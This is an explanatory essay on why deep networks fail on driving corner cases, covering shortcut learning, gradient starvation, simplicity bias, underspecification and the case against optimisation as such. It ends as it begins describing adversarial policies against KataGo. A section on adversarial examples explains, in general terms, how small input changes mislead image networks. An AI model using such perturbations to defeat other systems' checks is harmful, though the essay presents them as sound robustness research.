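# Deep learning, systematic generalisation and the corner-case problem in perception systems

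## What are systematic generalisation and corner cases?

Deep learning is a way of building computer systems from artificial neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers collect examples rather than writing the rules the system follows, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs closely match the examples. Networks trained this way label photographs, answer questions in English and control cars.

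Systematic generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly because one has learned the parts and the rule that combines them. A corner case, which many engineers call an "edge case", is a rare or unforeseen input or situation that a system handles badly. Corner cases matter in perception systems, which turn sensor readings into a description of objects, their positions and their motion, because a car may well act on a wrong description of the road. Critics of deep learning often cite corner cases as evidence that neural networks do not generalise systematically, and some of them blame the practice of optimising an objective as such. Some kinds of corner case support this criticism more than others.

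### Training, and what a test measures

Suppose a developer has n photographs, x₁ to xₙ, each with a correct label, y₁ to yₙ. A network with parameters θ turns a photograph x into an answer f_θ(x). A loss function ℓ compares the answer with the correct label and returns a number, which is small when the answer is good and large when it is bad. Training searches for the parameters that make the average of this number as low as possible:

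min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Training minimises a quantity called the objective function, or loss. A computer runs a batch of examples through the network, calculates which way to change each parameter to lower the loss, changes them all slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The developer wants a low loss on the inputs the system will meet in use. *Corner cases in machine learning processes* (Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick, 2024) sets out the standard distinction between "true risk" and "empirical risk". The true risk is the expected loss over all possible inputs, each weighted by its probability. Nobody can calculate it for a road network, so developers minimise the empirical risk, which is the average in the formula above, and use it as an estimate of the true risk. The estimate is good if the examples are independent draws from the same source as the future inputs.

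In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a catalogue of hazards, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) at Bosch point to the long tail of driving events, which are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of what happens. A finite collection of drives will miss some of them altogether. They also note that standard loss functions give every example the same weight, whereas safety engineers multiply how often something happens by how bad it is. If one kind of scene supplies one example in ten thousand, and the loss is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, failing on that scene raises the average loss by 0.0001, whether the scene contains a plastic bag or a child. Developers can correct for this by giving the important examples more weight or showing them to the network more often, but somebody has to decide in advance which examples those are.

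Developers usually test a trained network by measuring its accuracy on collected data that they held back from training. This test is in-distribution, meaning that its examples come from the same source as the training data. It will expose a network that has merely memorised individual examples, but it is a poor guide to accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source. A network that scores well on the test can therefore perform poorly after a distribution shift, which is a change of source between training and use.

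A held-out test can still overlap with the training data. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, gives driving models a score out of 100 for the paths they plan on recorded drives. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. The researchers retrained several models on data split by district, then compared the old and new versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Without training drives through the same places, the three models that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower. A model with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points, so the change in the mix of training data explains some of the drop but probably not most of it. The location of the losses also suggests this. For the model that lost most, the gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed the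 same spot and 0.7 points elsewhere. Some of the models with the original training also drew roads that were outside the cameras' view.

Moving to another city is a more obvious change of data source. SparseDrive, a driving model trained only on Boston data, had an average path error of 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%, according to *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving under Distribution Shifts* (2026). 3D object detectors also perform worse when moved between countries, and *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) traced most of this loss to differences in car size. Sensors capture a car from one side only, so a detector has to estimate its length from the cars in its training data. A detector trained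 on German data is therefore poorly prepared to estimate the length of a 5.3-metre Ford pickup.

### Systematic generalisation

A learner who knows what "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" mean should be able to carry out "jump twice" on first hearing it. The example follows experiments by Lake and Baroni (2017). *Generalization without Systematicity* gives the rule the learner needs as translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x), which means performing whatever action x stands for two times in a row. Because x is a variable, the rule applies to a new verb with no further learning.

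Lake and Baroni complicate the discussion of distributions above by observing that the training and test commands are very similar when described in terms of the rule, but differ in shallower statistics, such as which words occur next to each other. "Jump twice" is therefore routine for a learner that has the rule but strange to one that has only picked up word sequences.

The measurable version is a drop in accuracy: accuracy on the combinations in the training data, minus accuracy on unseen combinations of the same parts. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, gives it as a formula,

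gap = max(0, accuracy on A − accuracy on B)

where A is the base set of sentences and B holds the new sentences one can make by swapping parts of the same grammatical type. A network that guesses on everything has no gap either, so Duneau also computes a score that takes the accuracy on A into account. For yes-or-no tasks it is (1 − 2 × gap) × accuracy on A. A network with 95% on A and 90% on B has a gap of 0.05 and scores about 0.86, while one with 95% and 55% has a gap of 0.40 and scores 0.19.

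Real gaps can be at least that wide. Lake and Baroni's best networks got 99.8% of randomly held-out commands right, but only 1.2% of the combinations containing "jump" when that word had appeared alone in training. The image models in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) had near-perfect accuracy on combinations they had seen, but their accuracy fell by 60 to 80% on unseen ones.

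How hard such a test is depends on what the training data contained. Duneau cites a ranking by the philosopher Robert Hadley. In the weak sense, a system only has to handle a word in grammatical positions where it has already occurred, while in the strong sense it has to handle the word anywhere the grammar allows. "Jump twice" tests the strong sense if "jump" has only appeared alone. A system may also recombine short phrases well but fail on long ones, which Duneau treats separately as "productivity". Many authors call systematic generalisation "compositional generalisation", and *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) points out that the related term "combinatorial generalisation" has no agreed definition.

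There is a philosophical objection to measuring systematicity at all. The term entered the debate through Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that anyone able to understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and that a theory of the mind must explain why. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue that this challenge was never about behaviour. They imagine a language with only four sentences, built from two names and one relation. A list of the four sentences would be enough to produce flawless behaviour, but it would not explain why all four are on it. Generalisation, which they define as success on new inputs, would not explain this either.

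The objection is fair, but it is weaker against a test on unseen combinations than against accuracy in general. A list fails on any sentence missing from it, so if accuracy drops only slightly on combinations absent from the training data, the network is not simply using a list. This result does not show which rule the network has, or whether it has one rule or several. Systematic generalisation is defined partly by why the network succeeds, and establishing that always takes more evidence than a score.

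### Corner cases on the road

Engineers have never fully agreed on what a corner case is. In *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) report one proposal for distinguishing corner cases from edge cases. Under this proposal, an edge case is a single extreme condition, such as exceptionally poor visibility, while a corner case is a rare combination of ordinary conditions, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking ahead. Their survey covers both because the literature uses the terms interchangeably.

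The definitions differ in substance. Heidecker and colleagues count an input as a corner case if its expected loss, weighted by its relevance to the task, exceeds some threshold, so a cyclist a few metres ahead counts for more than one far away. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) instead defines a corner case as an input, with its correct label, whose probability under the training distribution is close to zero. On this definition, an input stops being a corner case once developers add it to the training set, and a network can get a corner case right. Abrecht and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a network that meets an unfamiliar sign requiring drivers to stop. If it mistakes the sign for a different one that also means stop, the car still does the right thing.

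The best-known classification sorts corner cases by what is unusual about the scene. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) arranges camera corner cases on five levels, from those that should in theory be easiest to detect to those that should be hardest.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the image is faulty | A leaf has fallen on the windscreen |
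| Domain | The general appearance or setting has changed | Piles of snow line the city streets |
| Object | Something unknown is present | A person crosses with a wheeled walking frame |
| Scene | Known objects appear in an unusual place or number | A demonstration fills the city centre |
| Scenario | The oddity or danger lies in how events unfold over time | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer |

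Heidecker and colleagues describe a later version of the scheme that also covers laser and radar sensors, and they add levels for faults in the machine learning itself, such as wrong labels in the training data or a poorly calibrated model.

The weakness of a list of examples is that it describes what people find unusual. Breitenstein and colleagues count a rush-hour traffic jam as a scene-level anomaly. Schmidt and colleagues object to that sort of entry because BMW and Daimler have automated driving systems that operate only in traffic jams. The scenario level has a different problem, because it includes risky situations that the training data do contain, such as overtaking a cyclist. In those situations, the system may perceive everything correctly and still have difficulty deciding how to drive.

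### Combination, novelty and degradation

A corner case can be a new combination of known parts, a new kind of object, or a degraded input. This distinction cuts across the five levels and matters more than they do when asking whether networks generalise systematically, because only a failure on a new combination of known parts is strictly a failure of systematic generalisation. Three scenes from Breitenstein and colleagues' list illustrate the difference.

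After a storm, a tree lies across a city street. The training data contain many trees and streets, but the trees stand upright beside the road. If the network can detect upright trees and free road, and still reports this road as free, it recognises the parts but fails to combine them. This is the same kind of failure as in the "jump twice" example. The same fault can also produce false alarms. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) lists people on a billboard among scene-level cases, and Heidecker and colleagues show a detector that mistakes an advertisement printed on a cab for a real person.

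If a perception system's training data contains no bears, the system cannot recognise a bear in the middle of a residential road by recombining cars, pedestrians and lamp posts. Many perception systems contain a closed-set detector, which can only assign objects to a fixed list of classes, so it must either misclassify the bear or miss it. People do better largely because they have learned about bears elsewhere. New kinds of object also appear as the world changes, and their absence from earlier training data is not a failure of reasoning. E-scooters, for example, were once missing from the training data of every driving system.

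At the end of a tunnel on a sunny day, the camera overexposes and much of the image turns white. Everything outside may be ordinary, but the information in the white areas has not reached the network, and even perfect knowledge of how road scenes fit together would not recover it. Degradation also varies in severity. When Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to city images, one network's score for labelling the pixels correctly was 75.8 in the lightest fog and 68.5 in the densest.

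The borders between these cases depend on the training data. A bear is a new kind of object for a network trained only on street scenes, but it may be a familiar animal in an odd place for one also trained on millions of captioned photographs from the internet. In the second case, a failure does count against systematic generalisation. The borders also depend on what counts as a part. A network with a general category for solid things in its lane could stop for the bear without having a class for bears. Some changes are hard to classify. Breitenstein and colleagues treat the drive from continental Europe to Britain as a domain shift, but the cars, lanes and signs are mostly familiar and only their arrangement has changed.

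In robotics, *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) makes a similar separation mathematically. It proves an upper limit on how much a robot's performance can drop when its instructions change. The limit is the sum of three terms: how far the individual subtasks differ from those in training, how far familiar subtasks occur in unfamiliar combinations, and how far the situations and actions that go with a given instruction have changed. The last term covers more than changes such as a dirty lens, but the result confirms that a drop in performance after a change of source can have several causes at once, and that low training loss guarantees nothing about any of them.

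Driving benchmarks rarely separate failures of systematic generalisation from other failures. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) pairs familiar simulated routes with altered versions that have the same location and traffic. Across seven driving models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the altered routes. The pairing makes this a careful measurement of the alterations' effect, but the alterations include parked cars at unusual angles, animals in place of pedestrians, and changed textures on stop signs. A parked car at an odd angle tests recombination, while an animal the models have never trained on does not, so the average alone does not show how much of the loss is a failure of systematic generalisation.

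## How does minimising a loss lead a network to shortcuts?

If almost every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a network can reach a low loss by detecting grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes recognition systems that correctly labelled cows on Alpine pastures but missed or mislabelled cows beside the sea. This is a failure of systematic generalisation in the strict sense, because a cow on a beach is a new combination of two familiar things.

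*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on held-out data from the same source but fails once an incidental correlation no longer holds. The paper gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore separate them by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared elsewhere. People would use shape, but nothing in the training data marks shape as the intended rule.

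The loss is only one influence on which rule a network learns. Geirhos and colleagues also list the architecture, the training data and the optimisation procedure. For example, a convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because it applies the same small filters across the whole picture. The loss matters because a network can lower it by using any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the object. One pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

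### The pull of each example

Networks that sort pictures into classes usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is called the logistic loss when there are two classes. Suppose a network has to separate cows from camels, and gives each picture a score that is positive for "cow" and negative for "camel". The margin m of a picture is this score for a cow and minus the score for a camel, so a large positive margin means a confident correct answer. The loss on the picture is

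ln(1 + e^(−m))

and the picture pulls on the network's weights, which are its adjustable parameters, with strength

1/(1 + e^m)

A picture's pull is the rate at which the loss falls as its margin grows. The picture's effect on a weight is this pull multiplied by the weight's influence on the picture's score. The pull is 0.982 at margin −4, 0.5 at margin 0 and 0.018 at margin 4.

A network might train on 1,000 pictures of cows, all on grass. At the start, when every margin is about 0, the pictures pull on the weights with a total strength of 500. Grass is easy to detect, so the weights that respond to it grow quickly. Once the background alone has brought every picture to a margin of 4, the total pull has dropped to 18. The weights that might have come to detect a cow's shape now receive less than 4% of the original pull, so the network hardly learns the shape. Its average loss is 0.018, and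 it will do equally well on held-out pictures of cows in meadows.

Now suppose that 50 of the cows stand on sand, where the shortcut gives a margin of −4. Those 50 pictures exert a total pull of about 49, against about 17 from the other 950, and account for 92% of the loss. The two groups pull the background weights in opposite directions, and the stronger pull from the sand pictures weakens the network's association between grass and cows. If the camels mirror the cows, with 5% of them on grass, the pulls balance when the background contributes a margin of about 2.9. Both groups pull the weights that detect shape in the same direction, because the cow's shape is the same on grass and sand. At the balance point, their combined pull on those weights is 95, about five times what it was when every cow stood on grass.

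The network must then learn the shape or memorise the exceptions. Either will bring the training loss close to zero, but a network that has memorised 50 pictures will still misclassify a new picture of a cow on sand.

### Gradient starvation

The gradient lists the combined pull on each weight. Frequent features reduce the gradient available to rarer ones, so the network learns the rarer ones more slowly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation".

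*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) shows that a small change in the data can lead a network to a shortcut. The researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a plane, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual techniques against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary. The researchers also proved, for a simplified network with two interacting features, that strengthening the dominant feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

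Their best-known test uses handwritten digits, which the network must sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels are wrong, so no rule based on the digits can exceed 75% accuracy. Each digit is also red or green, and the colour matches the label 80 to 90% of the time in training but 10% in the test. Standard training reached 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test, which is much worse than guessing. A network trained on grey versions of the same digits scored 73.0%, so a network could learn the task from the shapes.

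Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. In the cow example, this penalty would keep the background from raising every margin so high that the pull disappears. Test accuracy on the coloured digits rose to 68.4%. The network still learned the colours, but was less confident about them, and the shapes could outweigh them. The researchers tuned the penalty on the test data, so a developer who does not know how the data will change should expect a smaller gain. On photographs of celebrities, a similar penalty raised accuracy on the hair colour of blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training data, from 40% to 83%, but average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

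These results left open whether the shortcut must be learned first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that it is in one setting close to the cow example. Each input is a list of d entries, all either +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry alone predicts the label. The third entry is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of cases. In a two-layer network trained on the logistic loss, the response to the shortcut grows first, and exponentially. Most examples then have large margins, which slows learning, and the response to the true rule remains small.

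The outcome then depends on the exceptions. If λ shrinks quickly enough as the inputs get longer, as in a herd almost entirely on grass, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even when the data would be enough to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. If λ stays constant, as in a herd with a steady share of cows on sand, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually also learns the true rule, in a separate group of neurons, but retains the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that another simplified model learns the shortcut faster early in training if the shortcut's signal is strong enough.

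### Simplicity bias

The cow example assumes that grass is easier to learn than shape. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using one feature alone. A feature that needs one piece is simpler than one that needs four. "Simplicity bias" is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simpler features.

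Shah and colleagues measured the strength of this bias using pairs of small pictures, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a vehicle. The vehicle was always a car under a 0 and a truck under a 1, so either half was enough to give the answer, although the vehicles are harder to tell apart. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pairs, and all four reached 100% accuracy. Swapping the vehicles at random then made no difference to the networks' answers, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks had learned nothing usable from the vehicles, even though one of the four designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on vehicles alone.

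The bias can also lower accuracy on the ordinary held-out test. In one synthetic dataset, a simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the more complex features could give 100%. Networks trained on all the features relied entirely on the simple one and scored about 95%. Trained without that feature, the same networks reached 100% with the same number of examples. On these datasets, neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately disturbed inputs made the networks use the complex features.

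In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) treat learning as compression to explain when a network will move on to a more complex feature. In their account, the best rule has the shortest total description, counting both the rule and the corrections needed to recover the labels.

Suppose, in the cow example, that 5% of the pictures are exceptions to the grass rule and that describing a cow's shape takes 10,000 bits more than describing grass. Recording which pictures are exceptions takes about 0.29 bits per picture, or 290 bits for 1,000 pictures and 29,000 bits for 100,000. The shortcut then gives the shorter total description up to about 35,000 pictures, and the shape rule does beyond that. If there were no exceptions, the shortcut would give the shorter total for any number of pictures. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks trained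 on a partly synthetic benchmark switched features in the order their theory predicts. The theory also predicts that more data can sometimes do harm, by leading a network to learn a complex clue that is itself unreliable.

### Why the same bias helps

Simplicity bias is also a leading explanation of why deep networks generalise at all. A large network can fit random labels, so it could in principle memorise its training data and learn nothing else. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a soft preference for simple solutions prevents this, so that training tends to end at a simple function that fits the data even though the network can represent very complicated ones.

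Wilson's illustration is a polynomial with many terms,

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_J x^J

and a loss that adds a penalty of γ^j w_j² for each term, where γ is greater than 1. The penalty is heavier for the higher powers. If the data lie on a straight line, countless settings of the weights fit them perfectly, but the straight line has the lowest penalty. If the data curve, the model uses as many of the higher powers as it needs. It can therefore be very flexible without overfitting.

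The argument has a mathematical counterpart, which limits how much worse a network can do on new examples than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true risk ≤ empirical risk + Δ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples, Δ is the range of the loss, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the learned function, given the architecture. The limit does not depend directly on the number of parameters, so it is tight even for an enormous network if training arrives at a function with a short description. Wilson cites a limit of this type for a network with millions of parameters that sorts small photographs into ten classes. This limit guarantees an error rate of at most 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

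This is a good answer to the charge that deep networks merely memorise, but it does not show that a network will recognise a cow on a beach. The formula assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data. "Grass means cow" is also a short rule that fits the data, so the formula covers it at least as well as the rule about shape. It guarantees few errors on more pictures of meadows, but that guarantee does not extend to pictures of beaches. Pezeshki and colleagues similarly think that gradient starvation protects a network from overfitting when the dominant features remain reliable in use, and harms it when they do not. The synthetic dataset on which networks stopped at 95% suggests that the bias can be too strong even when the source stays the same, although Shah and colleagues designed that dataset to expose the bias.

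Researchers also disagree about where the bias comes from. Shah and colleagues attribute it to the training procedure. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes evidence that untrained networks with random weights already favour simple functions because of common components such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Wilson points to experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with a low loss, and the networks they found generalised competitively. If simple functions occupy most of the space of low-loss solutions, as Wilson suggests, changing the optimiser alone will not remove the bias.

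### Features a network has but does not use

A network that answers according to the background may still have learned to recognise the object. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The network must classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. In the standard version, 240 of the 4,795 training pictures (5%, as in the cow example) show a bird against the wrong background. The researchers varied this share and measured accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background that the network classified least accurately. They then replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey.

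| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, normal test pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks in the bottom row had never trained on images of birds against the wrong background, and they failed badly on such images. But when the background was removed, they recognised birds almost as well as the other networks.

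The earlier layers of such a network compute features of the picture, and the last layer weighs them to produce an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and retrained only the last one, on a small set with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy on the standard version rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On the celebrity photographs, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%.

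These results count against the idea that a shortcut always stops a network from learning anything else. One reason for the difference is that the Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and so did not have to learn about birds from scratch. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit on top predicted the label perfectly, the networks got every picture in the worst group wrong. The last layer's inputs still contained enough information to recover the harder half when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the label only 99% or 95% of the time, the harder half could be recovered in all three cases.

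Starvation thus seems severe when the shortcut has no exceptions and the intended feature is much harder to learn. In milder cases, the network learns both but gives the shortcut too much weight. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the severe case by training a network several times, each time preventing changes along the directions that mattered most in earlier rounds. This forced the network to learn complex features that ordinary training had missed.

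Retraining the last layer requires someone to know which correlation is misleading and to collect examples that break it. It also cannot always make up for what the earlier layers lack. Image networks often classify by texture, whereas people go by shape. On pictures where the two conflict, a standard network followed the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Retraining its last layer on pictures without their original textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

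### Equal scores, different networks

In the stars-and-moons task, three rules fitted the data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in practical systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks with equally good scores on held-out data. The network a developer gets then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training.

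The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They ran stress tests, which measure performance under specific changes to the input. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Thirty copies of a larger model, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, averaged 86.2% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 46.2% on images with altered contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. A copy's ordinary score was a poor predictor of its score on the altered images.

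But the seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. A ResNet-50 two standard deviations above the average would still get only about 25% of the pixelated pictures right. The low average reflects a weakness that all the copies share, and underspecification explains why some have it slightly worse than others.

The differences could matter more in medicine, where a hospital might choose a network based on its test score. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies varied more on these images than on the ordinary test. Two copies stated probabilities that were almost equally accurate for the familiar cameras but differed markedly in accuracy for the new one. A similar test on skin conditions gave weaker evidence, because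 sampling noise could explain most of the variation between skin types.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the shortcut is the best way to score well. In one example of a shortcut, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network learned to rely on the marks. The ink may reflect information that is not in the picture, so a network that ignored it could score lower on the held-out test but be more useful in a clinic. In an underspecified task, a network that learns the intended rule scores as well as those that learn shortcuts, so a developer can use stress tests to look for it without giving up accuracy on the held-out test.

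### Predictive but fragile features

Some features predict the label well throughout the data but still make a network easy to mislead. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that cause a network to give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these changes work by altering faint patterns that distinguish the classes. They define a feature as a number f(x) computed from a picture x. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, and robust if this remains true after the most damaging small change to each picture. Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

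Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers might take a picture of a dog, choose the class "cat" at random, and change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classified the picture as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network only on pictures made this way and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

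A small part of that score may come from visible features that leaked into the altered pictures. To deal with this objection, the researchers ran a second version of the experiment in which they chose the new label according to the original class, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled as cats. A network that relied on visible content would then consistently learn the wrong answer and do worse than chance on normal pictures. The new network still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from patterns that people cannot see, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

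Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher constructed some adversarial examples that do not depend on fragile features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. Any rival explanation still has to account for the success of networks trained on pictures that look mislabelled.

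The grass behind a cow is an accident of where people take photographs, and more varied pictures would weaken the correlation. Collecting more ordinary photographs would not do the same for fragile features, because they are part of how the objects look in those photographs. Ilyas and colleagues describe two ways to stop a network from relying on them. One is to filter the training pictures so that mainly robust features remain useful, after which ordinary training produces a fairly robust network. The other is adversarial training, which changes the objective to

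min over θ of the average of max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)

where δ is any change to the picture within a fixed small size. The network now has to keep its loss low on the worst version of each picture, and a feature that a tiny change can reverse no longer helps.

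## Is optimising an objective itself the problem?

Critics blame optimisation for different reasons. The most common claim is that a deep network cannot perceive anything it has not trained on, so it will always fail on corner cases. A narrower claim is that engineers often choose the wrong objective. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that optimising for a single skill achieves that skill by sacrificing generality. Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and colleagues go further and argue that pursuing any fixed objective tends to leave a network badly organised internally, even if its answers are perfect. These claims need different evidence, and one can be right even if another is wrong.

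### Perceiving the unfamiliar

The popular charge comes from a programmer who writes as Rebel Science. The Mind Matters web article *Programmer* quotes the original November 2022 blog post at length. Rebel Science defines generalisation as the ability to perceive an object without recognising it. Someone from the Amazon who had never seen a bicycle would still see its shape, size, parts and position at once, whereas a deep network "cannot perceive this bicycle" without earlier training on bicycles. Rebel Science also argues that corner cases are infinite, so no amount of data can cover them, and that the car industry wasted more than $100 billion finding this out.

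This is a fair description of a closed-set detector, but the fixed list of classes is a design choice. Engineers can also train a network to estimate how far away each visible surface is, or which parts of the space ahead are occupied. Both questions have correct answers for a bicycle whether or not the network has a class for it. The network may still answer them badly for unfamiliar shapes, but engineers can measure those errors. The claim that networks cannot generalise is false if taken literally, since Lake and Baroni's networks handled nearly all randomly held-out commands.

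The argument from infinity holds only if a network has to learn each corner case separately. A learner who knows the rule for "twice" can apply it to any number of verbs, and human drivers cope with new scenes after meeting a finite number of old ones. The premise was nearly true of the same networks when they failed on "jump", but Rebel Science does not show that it holds for deep learning in general. The post's other evidence, that bees generalise with just a million neurons, suggests only that generalisation does not require an enormous memory.

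### The wrong objective

A network can learn to steer a car from camera images paired with the steering angles that human drivers chose. The default loss for this kind of task is the mean squared error, the average of (y − a)², where y is the driver's angle and a is the network's. Henning argues in *Why an MSE Loss Might Make Your Self-Driving Car Crash* that this choice is dangerous.

Suppose that drivers who see a particular image choose various angles, with average μ. The expected loss for answering a is then

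E[(y − a)²] = Var(y) + (μ − a)²

The network cannot change the first term, the spread of the drivers' choices, but it can bring the second to zero by outputting their average. If an obstacle blocks the road and half the drivers steer 10 degrees left while the other half steer 10 degrees right, the average is zero. Driving straight into the obstacle has an expected loss of 100. Swerving right matches half the drivers and differs from the rest by 20 degrees, so its expected loss is 200. Henning's own example is a lane that divides in two, where the average angle takes the car off the road between the branches.

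Changing the loss would help, whereas more data would only bring the network's answer closer to the average. If the network assigns a probability to each of a range of angles and is trained with the cross-entropy loss, its best answer at the obstacle is 50% for the left swerve and 50% for the right, and the car can take either. Minimising squared error amounts to assuming that good angles cluster around a single value in a bell curve, and the crash follows from that assumption. Henning acknowledges that navigation goals, lane detection and planning signals reduce the risk in a real car, but they do not correct the faulty assumption.

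This is an argument for a better loss, and the corrected system still learns by optimisation. Several failures described earlier also come from a faulty loss, such as one that gives a plastic bag and a child equal weight. But somebody has to notice the fault before it can be corrected. The argument also cannot explain failures in systems whose objective was exactly what their designers wanted.

### Skill without generality

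In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a high score on a task is little evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise the score with built-in knowledge or more training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, relative to its prior knowledge and experience, and designed the ARC puzzles to measure it. Optimising for one measure also encourages shortcuts in whatever it doesn't cover.

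One claim is that skill is poor evidence of generality. A stronger claim is that optimising for skill reduces generality. The board game Go is a good test of both, because winning is clearly a well-chosen objective.

KataGo is the strongest Go program with public code. It learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, while a search looks ahead. Researchers measure the search in "visits", the number of steps it takes before each move, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

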